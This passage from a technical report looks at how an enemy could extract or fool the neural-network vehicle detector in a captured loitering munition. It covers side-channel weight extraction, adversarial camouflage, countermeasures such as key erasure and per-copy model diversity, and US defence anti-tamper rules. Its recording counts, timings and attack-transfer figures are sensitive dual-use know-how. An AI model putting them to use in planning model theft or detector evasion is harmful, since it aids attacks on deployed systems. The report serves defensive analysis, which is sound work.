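| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Collecting the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning them in time | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculating one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
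| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The networks were untrained, with random weights. EfficientNetB0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so the researchers recovered about 0.2% of them on the older module and 0.006% on the newer one. They showed that these chips leak weights, which earlier work had not demonstrated for graphics processors, but they did not steal a working model.

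### From 316 weights to five million

At five minutes per weight, extracting a model with five million weights would take about 48 years, but a thousand workers in parallel would need about 17 days. The attacker does not have to repeat the recordings for each weight, so the attack mostly requires computing power. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting the full model was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a state.

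The 17-day estimate is a minimum, and probably far too low for the 8-bit model on the Orin Nano. In that model's first layer, each partial sum depended on one unknown weight, so the attacker had only 256 values to test. In deeper layers, the processor adds four products in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. For the Jetson Nano, testing about 35,000 candidates took six minutes. At that rate, one group of four weights would take about 500 days, though perhaps less with fewer recordings.

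An attacker can avoid this by making three of the four inputs zero, so that only one weight affects the result. This is simple in the first layer, but the inputs to a deeper layer are the outputs of the layer before it, so the attacker can only influence them indirectly. They can search for images that produce zeros in the right places, or collect many more recordings and keep the ones where those zeros occur by chance. If half the inputs were zero at random, one recording in eight would have zeros in all three places. A weight took 300,000 useful recordings on average, so the attacker would need to collect about 2.4 million.

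Splitting the work among a thousand workers also has limits. The workers can divide one layer between them, but they can't start on the next until that layer is finished, because calculating the next layer's inputs requires the weights of the layers before it. An error in an early layer affects everything after it.

### Tensor Cores and fine-tuned models

Newer graphics processors have Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *BarraCUDA* attacked only the general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network that ran on the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano.

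The researchers predicted the combined signal of all the calculations that use the same weight at the same moment, instead of treating all but one as noise. Because a network also reuses each weight many times as it scans an image, they combined measurements from different moments in the same recording. With three of these combined, the correct value of one weight ranked first among the candidates after about 10,000 recordings.

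The improvement over the earlier attack is harder to judge than *Kraken* suggests. The paper says in one sentence that the attack needs an average of 300,000 recordings per weight without this combining, and in the next that it needs 100,000. It contrasts this with millions for *BarraCUDA*, but *BarraCUDA* reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same module. A similar number would still be progress, because the new target was harder to attack: it did more in parallel and ran at a higher clock speed. The new attack still needed chosen inputs, with three of every four set to zero.

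*Kraken* also points out that an attacker may not need to extract every weight. Developers often adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the addition might be two narrow tables, one with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and one with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The attacker downloads the million original weights and only has to recover the 16,000 new ones. At five minutes each, that takes 56 days one at a time, or 80 minutes with a thousand workers in parallel.

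This shortcut depends on how the contractor prepared the model. If the munition stores the small tables separately, the captor has to recover only those. If the contractor merged them into the original table, almost every weight in it has changed, but the changes follow a simple pattern that might still save the captor work. If the contractor retrained all the weights, the shortcut helps less, though fine-tuned weights often stay near their starting values, which could narrow the captor's guesses. The grey-box access that helps a transfer attack may therefore also make extraction easier.

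The same researchers detected signals from a large desktop graphics processor one metre away through glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three tests. They call this a proof of concept without much practical use yet. A captor who has the computer on a bench doesn't need to measure from a distance.

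### Why a deep trained model resists

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected the number of recordings needed to stay the same for deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, tested this by simulating an attacker who sees the exact number of ones or changed digits, which no real probe can do. Even with this advantage, the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with depth.

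| Target | Layers | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 attacked | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

For the networks, these are the numbers of recordings needed to make a copy about as accurate as the original, not an exact copy. Going from 8 layers to 11 quadrupled the number. If that growth continued, 21 layers would take about two million recordings, but this is only a rough guide because it compares different networks. A small amount of noise could make the number a hundred times larger. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings.

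One reason deeper layers are harder to read is that a trained network discards information. It turns very different pictures of trucks into much the same answer, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less from image to image. The attack depends on that variation to separate good guesses about the weights from bad ones. Real images of the kind the model was built for gave more variation than random ones, so drone footage would help a captor. *BarraCUDA* used random weights and looked only at the first layers, so it could not reveal this problem.

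Rounding is another cause. A 16-bit floating-point number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. Suppose the partial sum is 8 and the next input is 0.1. A weight of 0.48 gives 8.048 and a weight of 0.50 gives 8.050, but the processor rounds both to 8.046875. The attacker therefore cannot use that step to distinguish the two weights, whatever equipment they have. This problem does not arise when the processor adds whole numbers, as the Orin Nano did with the 8-bit model.

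Rounding matters less to an enemy who wants to fool the detector than to one who wants a perfect copy. If 0.48 and 0.50 give the same result in most of the processor's calculations, a copy with the wrong value will behave almost identically. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes far fewer recordings than an exact one, and they list designing evasion attacks among its possible uses. An approximate copy would still be a surrogate, but probably a much better one than a public detector.

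Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack on an edge device that has recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), reports that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models from an accelerator. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, by Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), also cites complete extractions from microcontrollers, which are small, simple processors. These claims can all be true if the fully extracted models were small, unlike a vehicle detector, which usually has dozens of layers.

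### Fast chips hide more than slow ones

When a chip performs many calculations at once, each is partly hidden by the others. Brosch and colleagues calculated the ratio of one calculating unit's signal to the combined signal of the other units. If n units were independent and produced equally strong signals, the ratio would be 1/(n − 1), or about 0.07 for 16 units. In their simulation, which left out all other noise, the ratio approached zero beyond 16 units. They note that attacks based on correlation often succeed even when the signal is this weak. But with enough units working in parallel, an attacker can no longer rely on the whole chip's power use and needs a probe that picks up the signal from a small part of the chip.

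The attacks on Jetson modules show that such probes can work even on a chip with 1,024 cores. Parallel hardware makes extraction slower and more expensive, but a contractor cannot count on it to prevent extraction.

Simple chips are much more exposed. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a 32-bit weight exactly from a microcontroller. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 recordings and every time with 263 or more. It recovered only the first weight the network used, after the researchers had made 50,000 recordings on the same board to learn its signal. The chip ran at 7.37 MHz, about 85 times slower than the Orin Nano in *BarraCUDA*. Still, a designer who moves a small network to a cheaper, slower processor should expect to lose some protection.

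Encrypting the model does not remove the signal either, because the processor still has to calculate with the decrypted weights. Kurian and colleagues cite work by Gongye and others as recovering an encrypted model from a commercial accelerator with high accuracy. Brosch and colleagues describe work by Gongye and others more cautiously, as feasible only in a simplified special case within the first two layers. If both mean the same experiment, the cautious description fits better with Qaiss and colleagues' finding that deep models are hard to recover.

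### What the countermeasures cost

Designers can make the signal harder to use by shuffling the order of the calculations or by masking, which mixes the data with random numbers so that the emission no longer matches any guess. Kurian and colleagues explain that neither is easy to add to an existing product, because shuffling relies on the chip doing one thing after another and masking usually needs specially designed circuits.

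One proposed defence needs no new hardware. The developer trains several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the device picks one at random for each image. An attacker who assumes that each weight stays the same across recordings then gets a blurred result.

Kurian and colleagues tested this on a Google Edge TPU, a small commercial AI chip. They measured the signal with a statistic, t, where values above 4.5 count as a detectable leak. For a version of EfficientNet with its first two layers protected, the defence reduced t by 71% in the first layer and by 49% in the second. It did not remove the leak. For the same level of noise, t grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker could make up for these reductions with about 12 times as many recordings for the first layer and 4 times as many for the second. If collecting them took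 a day before, it would now take up to 12 days. (This is only a rough guide, because a detectable leak is not the same as a successful extraction.)

The defence barely changed the accuracy, but it slowed the tested models by a factor of 2.6 to 5.6. The EfficientNet model took 62 milliseconds per image instead of 19.5, or about 16 frames per second instead of 51. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would travel 3.1 metres between frames instead of 1 metre. The contractor could fit a faster processor, which would raise the cost of every flight, or use a smaller network, which would reduce accuracy on every flight.

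Mohammadi and colleagues name drones among the devices that are especially open to side-channel attacks, and mention limited processing power, little tamper resistance and low-cost designs as reasons why some devices are hard to defend. An expendable munition has all of these problems. This is how the protections compare for such a munition:

| Protection | What it stops | Cost in weight and speed | Cost in money | Use on a cheap munition |
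|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Copying the memory chip | No weight, slower start-up | Low, mostly key management | Good |
| Secure boot | Running the captor's software | No weight, slower start-up | Low if the processor supports it | Good |
| Key erasure | Every attack that needs a running model | Perhaps a sensor and a small battery | Low, plus some munitions lost to false alarms | Good if reliable |
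| Several versions of each layer | Nothing outright, but slows measurement | 2.6 to 5.6 times slower in tests | Longer training | Poor in a fast dive |
| Masking | Much of the side-channel signal | Slower calculation | High if it needs a custom chip | Poor |
| Metal shielding | Measurement from a distance | Some weight | Low | Very poor, as the captor can remove it |

When Horvath and colleagues reported *BarraCUDA* to Nvidia, the company acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which a munition's owner cannot do.

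### What crash damage does to the odds

A crash can help either the captor or the owner, depending on what it breaks. If the model is unencrypted, the captor needs only one readable memory chip. If the model is encrypted and the key is in the processor, the memory chip and the processor must both survive. Queries and side-channel measurements require a working unit, though a skilled laboratory might repair a damaged board or move its chips to a new one.

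The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose that 1% of sorties leave the enemy a readable memory chip, that only 0.1% leave a computer that still runs, and that key erasure works on 99 out of 100 of those computers. The chance that the enemy captures a running computer with its keys intact is then 0.001% per sortie.

| What the enemy needs | Chance per sortie | At least one in 300 sorties | At least one in 10,000 sorties |
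|---|---|---|---|
| Readable memory chip (no encryption) | 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Running computer (encryption, no erasure) | 0.1% | 26% | Almost 100% |
| Running computer with its key (encryption and erasure) | 0.001% | 0.3% | 10% |

These shares are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. For a munition that an army uses in the thousands, encryption alone delays the first useful capture but doesn't prevent it. Erasure can keep the chance of a useful capture low even over 10,000 sorties, but only if it works almost every time and its failures are independent. A software fault that disables erasure on every munition would return the odds to those in the second row, possibly without anyone noticing.

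A useful capture in the last two rows also gives the enemy less than a capture in the first row, because they get a sealed computer that they can query and measure rather than a file of weights. The probability q that the enemy holds the exact weights may therefore stay well below the probability that they hold a working unit. But R_bb assumes an attacker who cannot query the model, so it is too optimistic once the enemy has a working unit, even if every weight is still secret.

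### Leaving the model at home

An army could avoid this by keeping the model off the munition. The munition would send its video to a computer behind the lines, which would run the detector and send back steering commands. Anyone who captured the munition would find no weights on it. The munition could also be cheaper, and the detector could be larger than one that fits on a small module.

If the enemy jams the radio link, the munition loses its detector at once. Even on a good link, the delay in sending video both ways makes it harder to hit a moving truck. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but it adds weight and limits how far the munition can fly.

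One compromise is to split the work between a large model behind the lines, which could search for targets while the link holds, and a small model on the munition, which only follows a target someone has already chosen. An enemy who captures the munition then gets only the small model. But that model guides the munition in the final approach, so an enemy who can fool it may still save the target.

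## Attacking the rest of the fleet, and replacing the model

Munitions of the same type normally carry the same model, so an enemy who perfects a paint scheme against one captured copy should be able to hide trucks from the whole fleet.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) states that an attack found on one copy of a model always works on the rest if every buyer gets an identical copy. "Always" is slightly too strong for munitions, because no two cameras record exactly the same frame. But a pattern that works from many distances and angles should also tolerate small differences between cameras.

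The work needed to develop an attack does not grow with the size of the fleet. A month in the laboratory would be hard to justify for fooling one munition, but easily worthwhile for fooling 10,000. If the contractor reuses a detector across weapons, an expendable drone could also expose the model running on an armoured vehicle that the enemy has never captured.

No public account describes an army completing the whole chain, from capturing a model to attacking the rest of the fleet. Civilian researchers have completed most of it with products they could buy or download. The three best-known cases date from 2019 and 2021, so they do not describe current products.

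### A car, an antivirus program and a phone

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on the driver-assistance computer of a Tesla Model S. The researchers took full control of the computer in their own car and found that its software was unencrypted. But they could not mount a white-box attack, because Tesla had converted the network to 8-bit arithmetic and compiled some of its layers into a form they could not read. So they fed images directly to the network and recorded its outputs.

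Each attempt took at least a second, which was too slow for methods that estimate gradients or train a surrogate. The researchers instead tested noise patterns in rounds of 50, moving each one towards the best patterns found so far. The network that controls the wipers estimates the probability of rain, and a barely visible change to the image raised its estimate from 0.01 to 0.82.

The researchers could not reproduce that change outside the car, so they put a television in front of the windscreen and used the car's responses to improve the picture until the wipers started on dry glass. In another test, a few small stickers on the road led the car's automatic steering towards the oncoming lane. Making the car overlook a real lane marking was harder and took patches that a driver would probably notice.

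The researchers needed control of their own car to develop these attacks, but a victim's car only has to see the screen or the stickers. They describe only one test car and did not show the attacks working on another, though any car with the same software would run the same network. In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its summary, Tesla called the demonstrations unrealistic, partly because a driver can override the steering at any time. A munition without an operator link has no such safeguard. The researchers do not say how long the project took, but Tesla said it took "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

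The attack on Cylance PROTECT was much quicker. This antivirus program used a neural network to classify files as malicious or harmless, and anyone who obtained the program could study it. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber analysed the engine and the model, and found a strong bias towards one computer game. When they added text from the game to a malicious file, the program usually classified it as harmless. The analysis, the attack and the blog post together took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

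Ashkenazy and Zini reported success with all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and with nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a rate of about 85%, and reports a rate of 50% from Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with a copy of the program can test every file beforehand and send only the ones that pass. Ashkenazy and Zini chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get a rival product from CrowdStrike and found that harder.

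Apple's NeuralHash is a network that turns a picture into a short code, so that a phone can compare the picture with known images without storing those images. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to look for child abuse images among photos users upload. An early version was already on people's phones. About two weeks after the announcement, a developer published a way to export the model from Apple's operating system, and within hours another researcher had made two unrelated pictures with the same code.

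Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a separate secret check on its servers would catch false matches. An army can use such a check only if its munitions can send images home, which rules it out for munitions that fly without a radio.

In the Cylance and NeuralHash cases, researchers could study the model on their own computers, and the attack followed within days or hours. In the Tesla case, researchers never read the network, but they could attack it by querying it through their own car.

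### Why retraining on the same data helps little

Once the owner knows that the enemy has the weights, the obvious response is to retrain the detector on the same imagery from a different random starting point. This will change almost every weight, but the new detector will still share many of the old one's mistakes. One of RAND's attackers had the target's data and architecture but not its weights, so it had what amounts to a retrained copy. It did almost as much damage as the attacker that had the weights.

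*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tested replacement models on four image-recognition tasks. Attacks computed on a leaked model succeeded 97.2% of the time against that model and 86.6% against its replacement. The replacements had been trained on extra images meant to make them differ from the leaked model, so ordinary retraining might give even less protection.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that attacks transferred far less often between classifiers they had trained separately on the same data. Depending on the attack and the dataset, only 5.4% to 27.0% of the attacks that succeeded on one classifier also worked on another.

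The two results probably differ mainly because of how far the attackers pushed images past the model's decision boundary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the attacker's own copy, so the altered image is only just past the boundary. A copy with a slightly different boundary will often classify it correctly, which is why the smaller change in the toy example fooled only the surrogate. Shan and colleagues' attackers pushed their images much further, and the leaked model gave the wrong answer with complete confidence on more than 97% of those made with projected gradient descent.

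The 86.6% figure is the better guide to what a determined enemy could do, because an army protecting its trucks has no reason to stop at the smallest change. Both figures come from digital changes to images, and painted changes would probably transfer less often.

Changing the architecture as well may not help much. Shan and colleagues tried several existing methods of training models so that attacks do not carry over between them. On average, each method withstood fewer than two leaks before attacks on the next version succeeded more than 20% of the time. Giving each version its own mix of architecture and training method made little difference overall and gave slightly worse results on CIFAR-10.

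The owner can also photograph the enemy's painted trucks and add the pictures to the training data. Zhang and colleagues at RAND write that once the owner detects an attack, updating a model against that specific example is often trivial. But the enemy still has the old weights and can use them to calculate a different pattern, which has a good chance of working on the updated model.

### Spare models on a shelf

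The RAND researchers suggest training the replacements in advance. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one of them. If there is a credible threat that someone has stolen its weights, the owner discards it and deploys another, so the enemy's white-box attack becomes a transfer attack.

The drawback is that each model learns from less data. When the researchers divided CIFAR-10 three ways, the resulting models had 10% to 12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a model trained on all the data. The undivided model had 8% accuracy when the attacker held its weights. Keeping replacement models trained this way therefore lowers accuracy under attack by 6 to 8 points while the weights are secret, but raises it by 2 to 4 points once the enemy has the weights of the model in use.

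Let q again be the probability that the enemy holds the deployed model's weights at the moment of an attack. If the divided models have 11% accuracy, the shelf is worthwhile only when

3q > 7(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 70%. The RAND researchers likewise say that shelving may be advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely.

Even this calculation overstates the benefit of keeping spare models on the shelf, because it assumes that the enemy learns nothing useful from the discarded model. The enemy would at least learn the architecture, and in RAND's tests that knowledge lowered the undivided model's score by 3 points. A similar loss would cancel most or all of the gain. The test also used a simple classifier and a single-step attack, so the 70% is only illustrative.

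Having a tested spare ready is still useful, and the owner can train every spare on all the data instead of dividing it. Those spares would be more accurate but would share more mistakes with the leaked model, so the owner would need a way to recognise attacks that carry over.

### Filtering out attacks on leaked versions

Shan and colleagues built a system called Neo that trains each version of a model to be slightly different, then uses the leaked versions to detect attacks on the current one.

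1. For each category, the developer adds unrelated pictures made by an image generator and labels them as that category. One version of a vehicle detector might learn to call certain flowers "truck", while another learns to call them "tank".
2. The developer trains the new version on the real images and the extra ones together, by minimizing

   Σ J(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ J(θ, x′, y′)

   The first sum covers the real images and their labels. The second covers the extra images, and λ sets how much they count.
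3. When a version leaks, the owner retires it and deploys the next one, along with a filter that contains every leaked version.
4. For each incoming image x, the filter takes the label y that the new version has chosen and calculates

   Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ J(θ_new, x, y) − J(θⱼ, x, y) ]

   where θⱼ is the weights of leaked version j. If Δ is above a threshold, the filter marks the image as a probable attack.

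The filter works because when an attacker optimizes an image against the leaked version, that version assigns unusually high confidence to the wrong label. The new version may assign the same label, but usually with lower confidence.

Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the label. The attacker alters a picture of a truck so that the leaked version labels it "ambulance" with 99% probability, for a loss of 0.01. The new version also labels it "ambulance", but with only 30% probability, for a loss of 1.20, so Δ is 1.19. For an ordinary picture of a truck, the two versions might give "truck" probabilities of 97% and 95%, so Δ would be about 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two pictures.

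After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks in every test, with its threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with a standard model. An attacker with several leaked versions can design one image to fool them all, and that image fits each version less closely. After seven leaks on CIFAR-10, the filter caught 81% of attacks.

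Shan and colleagues count a model as recovered if attacks on it succeed no more than 20% of the time. By that standard, Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the task and the attack. They tried seven ways of evading the filter, which reduced the average by at most 1.7 leaks. Deliberately weaker attacks left the filter less evidence, but fewer of them worked on the new version. The researchers concede that someone will probably design a better way around the filter.

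These are good results for a server, but a munition would have more trouble using the method:

- The filter has to run every leaked version on every image. After seven leaks, the time per image for the ImageNet model rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would travel about 4.6 metres in that time, and its own computer would be slower.
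- At 30 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate means three false alarms every two seconds. The munition would have to combine several frames before it could act on a warning.
- The tests used attacks that make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. If a detector simply misses a painted truck, it gives no label for the filter to check, so the developer would have to adapt the method.
- Each new munition would carry the retired models as well as the current one, so anyone who captured it could get them all.

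Neo is meant to work even if an attacker breaches the server repeatedly. Shan and colleagues assume that the owner notices each breach, that the training data stay on a separate offline computer, and that the attacker has only limited access to the new version until the next breach. A contractor can keep its training data offline, but the army has to send the new version to the front, where the enemy may soon capture it.

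### A different copy for every munition

The owner could make the copies different from the start, so that no single capture reveals the whole fleet. Suppose the fleet carries m versions in equal numbers, and the enemy captures one. If s is the success rate of an attack on the captured version and r is the rate at which it works on any other version, the average success rate across the fleet is

s/m + r · (1 − 1/m)

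The computation needed to train models jointly so that attacks do not carry over grows very quickly as models are added, and the largest such set cited by Zhang, Xu and colleagues has six. With six versions and s = 97%, the average success rate is about 89% if r is 87%, and about 21% if r is 5.5%. As long as r is lower than s, adding more versions moves the average closer to r but never below it. How much the versions differ therefore matters more than how many there are.

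Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore looked for efficient ways to make many different copies from one trained model. Their best method adds to each copy a small component determined by a secret random number. The component changes the model's scores slightly, so that an attacker's search ends at a mistake that only this copy makes. A simpler method mixes each category's score with that of another category, chosen at random for each copy.

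This is how often a successful attack on one copy also worked on another, across three kinds of attack:

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Same model, mixed scores | 20.5–34.0% | 7.9–19.8% |
| Same model, extra component | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Trained separately, with extra component | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

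The extra component takes up 2 kilobytes and adds 0.4 milliseconds to a calculation of 3.5 milliseconds. It lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on traffic signs. Training a separate copy took 3,800 seconds on one graphics processor. Training one for each of 10,000 munitions would take one processor about 440 days, or a hundred processors four to five days. A detector would take longer to train than this small classifier, but an army could probably afford the computing.

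The low rates in the table come from attacks that stop at the smallest sufficient change, and they depend on the attacker being able to query their own copy but not read its weights. The table does not cover a captor who has the weights. That captor may be able to do better, because the extra component is separate from the original model. They could remove it and attack the original, which all the copies share unless the owner trained them separately.

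In another experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues did give the attacker the weights, to test what happens when several buyers pool their copies. The attacker averaged the outputs of the pooled models and attacked the average. As the number of pooled copies grew, attacks on a new copy became more successful and the protection from the extra component shrank roughly in proportion. Adding the component still worked better than separate training alone.

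At the 1% capture rate assumed earlier, 10,000 sorties would give the enemy about 100 different models to pool. If each munition carries a unique model, the enemy never has the exact weights of the next one to arrive. But the owner can hardly treat that model as a black box to an enemy that has 100 closely related models.

Using different copies of the model might also help the owner discover a capture. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack computed on one copy would carry traces of that copy, so a seller who kept records could identify the source. An army that photographed a truck painted with such an attack could, in principle, work out which munition the enemy had studied. Nobody seems to have tried this with paint, which would lose much of the attack's fine detail.

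### Noticing, updating and retesting

Every form of replacement depends on someone noticing that the enemy has the model. A company may find evidence of an intruder in its server logs. But a loitering munition doesn't return whether it hits a truck or lands intact in a field, so its absence doesn't show that the enemy has captured it. An owner who treated each unexplained loss as a leak might have to replace the model every day.

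The RAND researchers give no fixed time for noticing an attack on a military AI system. They say it depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks, and on statistical alerts. Let h be the usual share of strikes that succeed, and let d be the drop that the attack causes. As a rough guide, the drop stands out clearly from chance (by three standard deviations) after

n ≈ 9 · h(1 − h) / d²

strikes. Suppose 70% of strikes normally succeed, but only 20% do against trucks with the enemy's pattern. If every truck has the pattern, the owner should notice after about eight strikes. If one truck in ten has it, overall success falls only to 65%, and noticing takes about 750 strikes. An enemy who saves the pattern for one important convoy may leave no trace in the statistics until the convoy has passed.

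The RAND researchers expect the next steps to be faster. They estimate days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to distribute software and weeks to train personnel. They draw on the history of radio and radar in the Second World War, when it was important to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue another.

Cylance could fix its product more easily than an army could replace a leaked model. Skylight published its attack on 18 July 2019, and by 21 July Cylance was automatically sending a fix to computers that connected to its service. Yet the attack still worked on the home edition on 7 September, according to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). Munitions in sealed crates do not connect to anything, so soldiers would have to find the crates, open them and load the new model into each munition. Any munitions they missed would still carry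 the leaked model.

A quick fix may also be too narrow. Cylance said the problem was fully fixed. CERT Coordination Center agreed that the update should stop the published attack, but thought attackers would almost certainly be able to devise new ones against what remained of the model. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that a simple blacklist would be easy to defeat, and that a proper solution would require changing the model's inputs, retraining it and validating it rigorously.

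For a munition, validation means repeating the acceptance test, since a new version may miss vehicles that the old one found. The tester should also compute attacks on the leaked version and try them on its replacement, a test the original model did not need. A good score against public surrogates would not be enough, because the enemy now has a much better surrogate. If the owner gives every munition a different copy, the tester can examine only a sample. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy without an attack varied little between copies with the extra component, so a sample may be enough to measure that accuracy. It would be less informative about the blind spots, which the owner has deliberately made different in each copy.

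The owner can do most of this work before any leak by training several versions, testing them against one another and storing them offline. Replacing the model would then take only as long as distributing the new version. But a thief who broke into the store would get all the future versions at once.

The enemy will also start trying to capture the new version as soon as it flies. If an army uses it as heavily as Ukraine reportedly uses the Hornet, at about 110 a day, and one sortie in 1,000 leaves the enemy a running computer, the enemy will capture one about every nine days on average. Seven recoveries, roughly Neo's lowest average, would then last about nine weeks. With reliable key erasure and one useful capture in 100,000 sorties, a single version would last about two and a half years on average. Even a captor who cannot read the new weights can query the model without limit, which the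 attackers in Shan and colleagues' study could not do.

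## What defence rules say about capture and about test attackers

The US Department of Defense (which began calling itself the Department of War in 2025) writes separate rules for protecting the technology in weapons that an enemy might obtain and for the tests that a weapon has to go through. The engineer who decides how a munition erases its key follows the first set, and the tester who tries painted patterns on its detector follows the second.

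### Protection that may only delay the enemy

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last amended in 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information. The purpose is to make it harder for an enemy to develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system. The definition fits camouflage calculated from a captured detector, which is a countermeasure, although the directive never mentions neural networks.

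The definition counts a delay as a success. How much a delay is worth depends on how long the owner keeps using the same model:

W = L − c − d

Here L is how long one version of the model stays in service, c is the time until the enemy first captures a usable copy, and d is the time they then need to read it and prepare an attack. W is the exposure window, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the enemy captures a munition after one month and needs six more months to read the model and prepare an attack. If the model stays in service for three years, the exposure window is 29 months. If the owner replaces the model every six months, the enemy never has a white-box attack ready before the version it targets is replaced, though an attack on the old version may still work on the new one.

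The directive requires protection in proportion to the consequences of a compromise and the weapon's expected exposure to the enemy, but it sets no minimum delay. For details, DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from the university that trains the department's buyers, refers programmes to separate guidelines that they have to request.

The programme manager lists what needs protection, and the official who approves the programme at each major stage approves that list and the anti-tamper plan. The Air Force runs anti-tamper policy for the whole department and advises that official in writing on whether the plan is adequate. The directive also requires each service to evaluate the protections independently of the programme that built them.

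### Whether a detector's weights qualify

Anti-tamper applies only to critical program information, so it covers model weights only if someone first designates them as such. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines this information as elements of US capability that give forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. Its examples include software algorithms and specific hardware. The instruction does not mention trained models or weights, but its examples are not exhaustive, so a programme manager could include them.

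DAU adds a list of things that do not qualify, including unmodified commercial products and a system's vulnerabilities and weaknesses. Applied to a munition, the definitions seem to give these results:

| Part of the munition | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial computer module, used as sold | Does not qualify | Unmodified commercial product |
| Public detector, used as downloaded | Almost certainly does not qualify | Anyone can download it |
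| Public detector fine-tuned on secret imagery | Could qualify | Modified, and may give an advantage |
| List of the detector's known blind spots | Does not qualify, but may be classified | DAU excludes weaknesses |

Leaving out an unmodified public detector makes sense, because anti-tamper cannot hide weights that the enemy can download.

Fine-tuned detectors are harder to classify. DAU suggests that an element may qualify if it gives a clear technological advantage in war, if another programme has already listed it, or if it involves a unique critical method with no substitute. A good vehicle detector might meet none of these conditions, since an enemy could train a similar one from the same public base. But an enemy who wants to hide trucks needs only to know what the detector gets wrong, so a programme manager who asks what the enemy could build with the weights will underestimate the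 damage. A leaked detector would have a shorter useful life in combat, which is one of the possible consequences DAU lists.

If the weights do qualify, the programme rates the risk on three factors:

- consequence, meaning the military advantage lost and the time and resources needed to regain it;
- exposure, meaning the likelihood that an adversary obtains the weapon through battlefield loss or export;
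- threat, meaning the adversary's interest and skill in obtaining the information.

DAU tells programmes to assume the highest exposure level by default, which is the level for exported weapons. A programme manager therefore assumes that an enemy can get the weapon unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

The rules also cover detectors that contractors reuse. If a programme takes over critical information from another programme, DAU tells it to reassess the exposure and the consequences for its own weapon. An army that moved a detector from an armoured vehicle to an expendable drone would have to check whether the old protections were still enough. The instruction requires equivalent protection across programmes because the enemy can read the model from whichever weapon protects it least.

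### Why programmes found the policy hard to carry out

The department has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999, but *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that programme managers lacked the information to apply it. GAO interviewed officials from 14 programme offices, seven of them in detail.

The first difficulty was deciding what was critical. Managers largely used their own judgement, and the services did not agree on the terms. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as critical, while the Navy put software and hardware in separate categories. One Air Force office spent two years trying different ways to draw up its list. Another office identified critical information in its system, but the office in charge of a similar system in another service found none and planned no protection. If two weapons carried the same detector,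 such disagreements could leave its weights encrypted on one and readable on the other.

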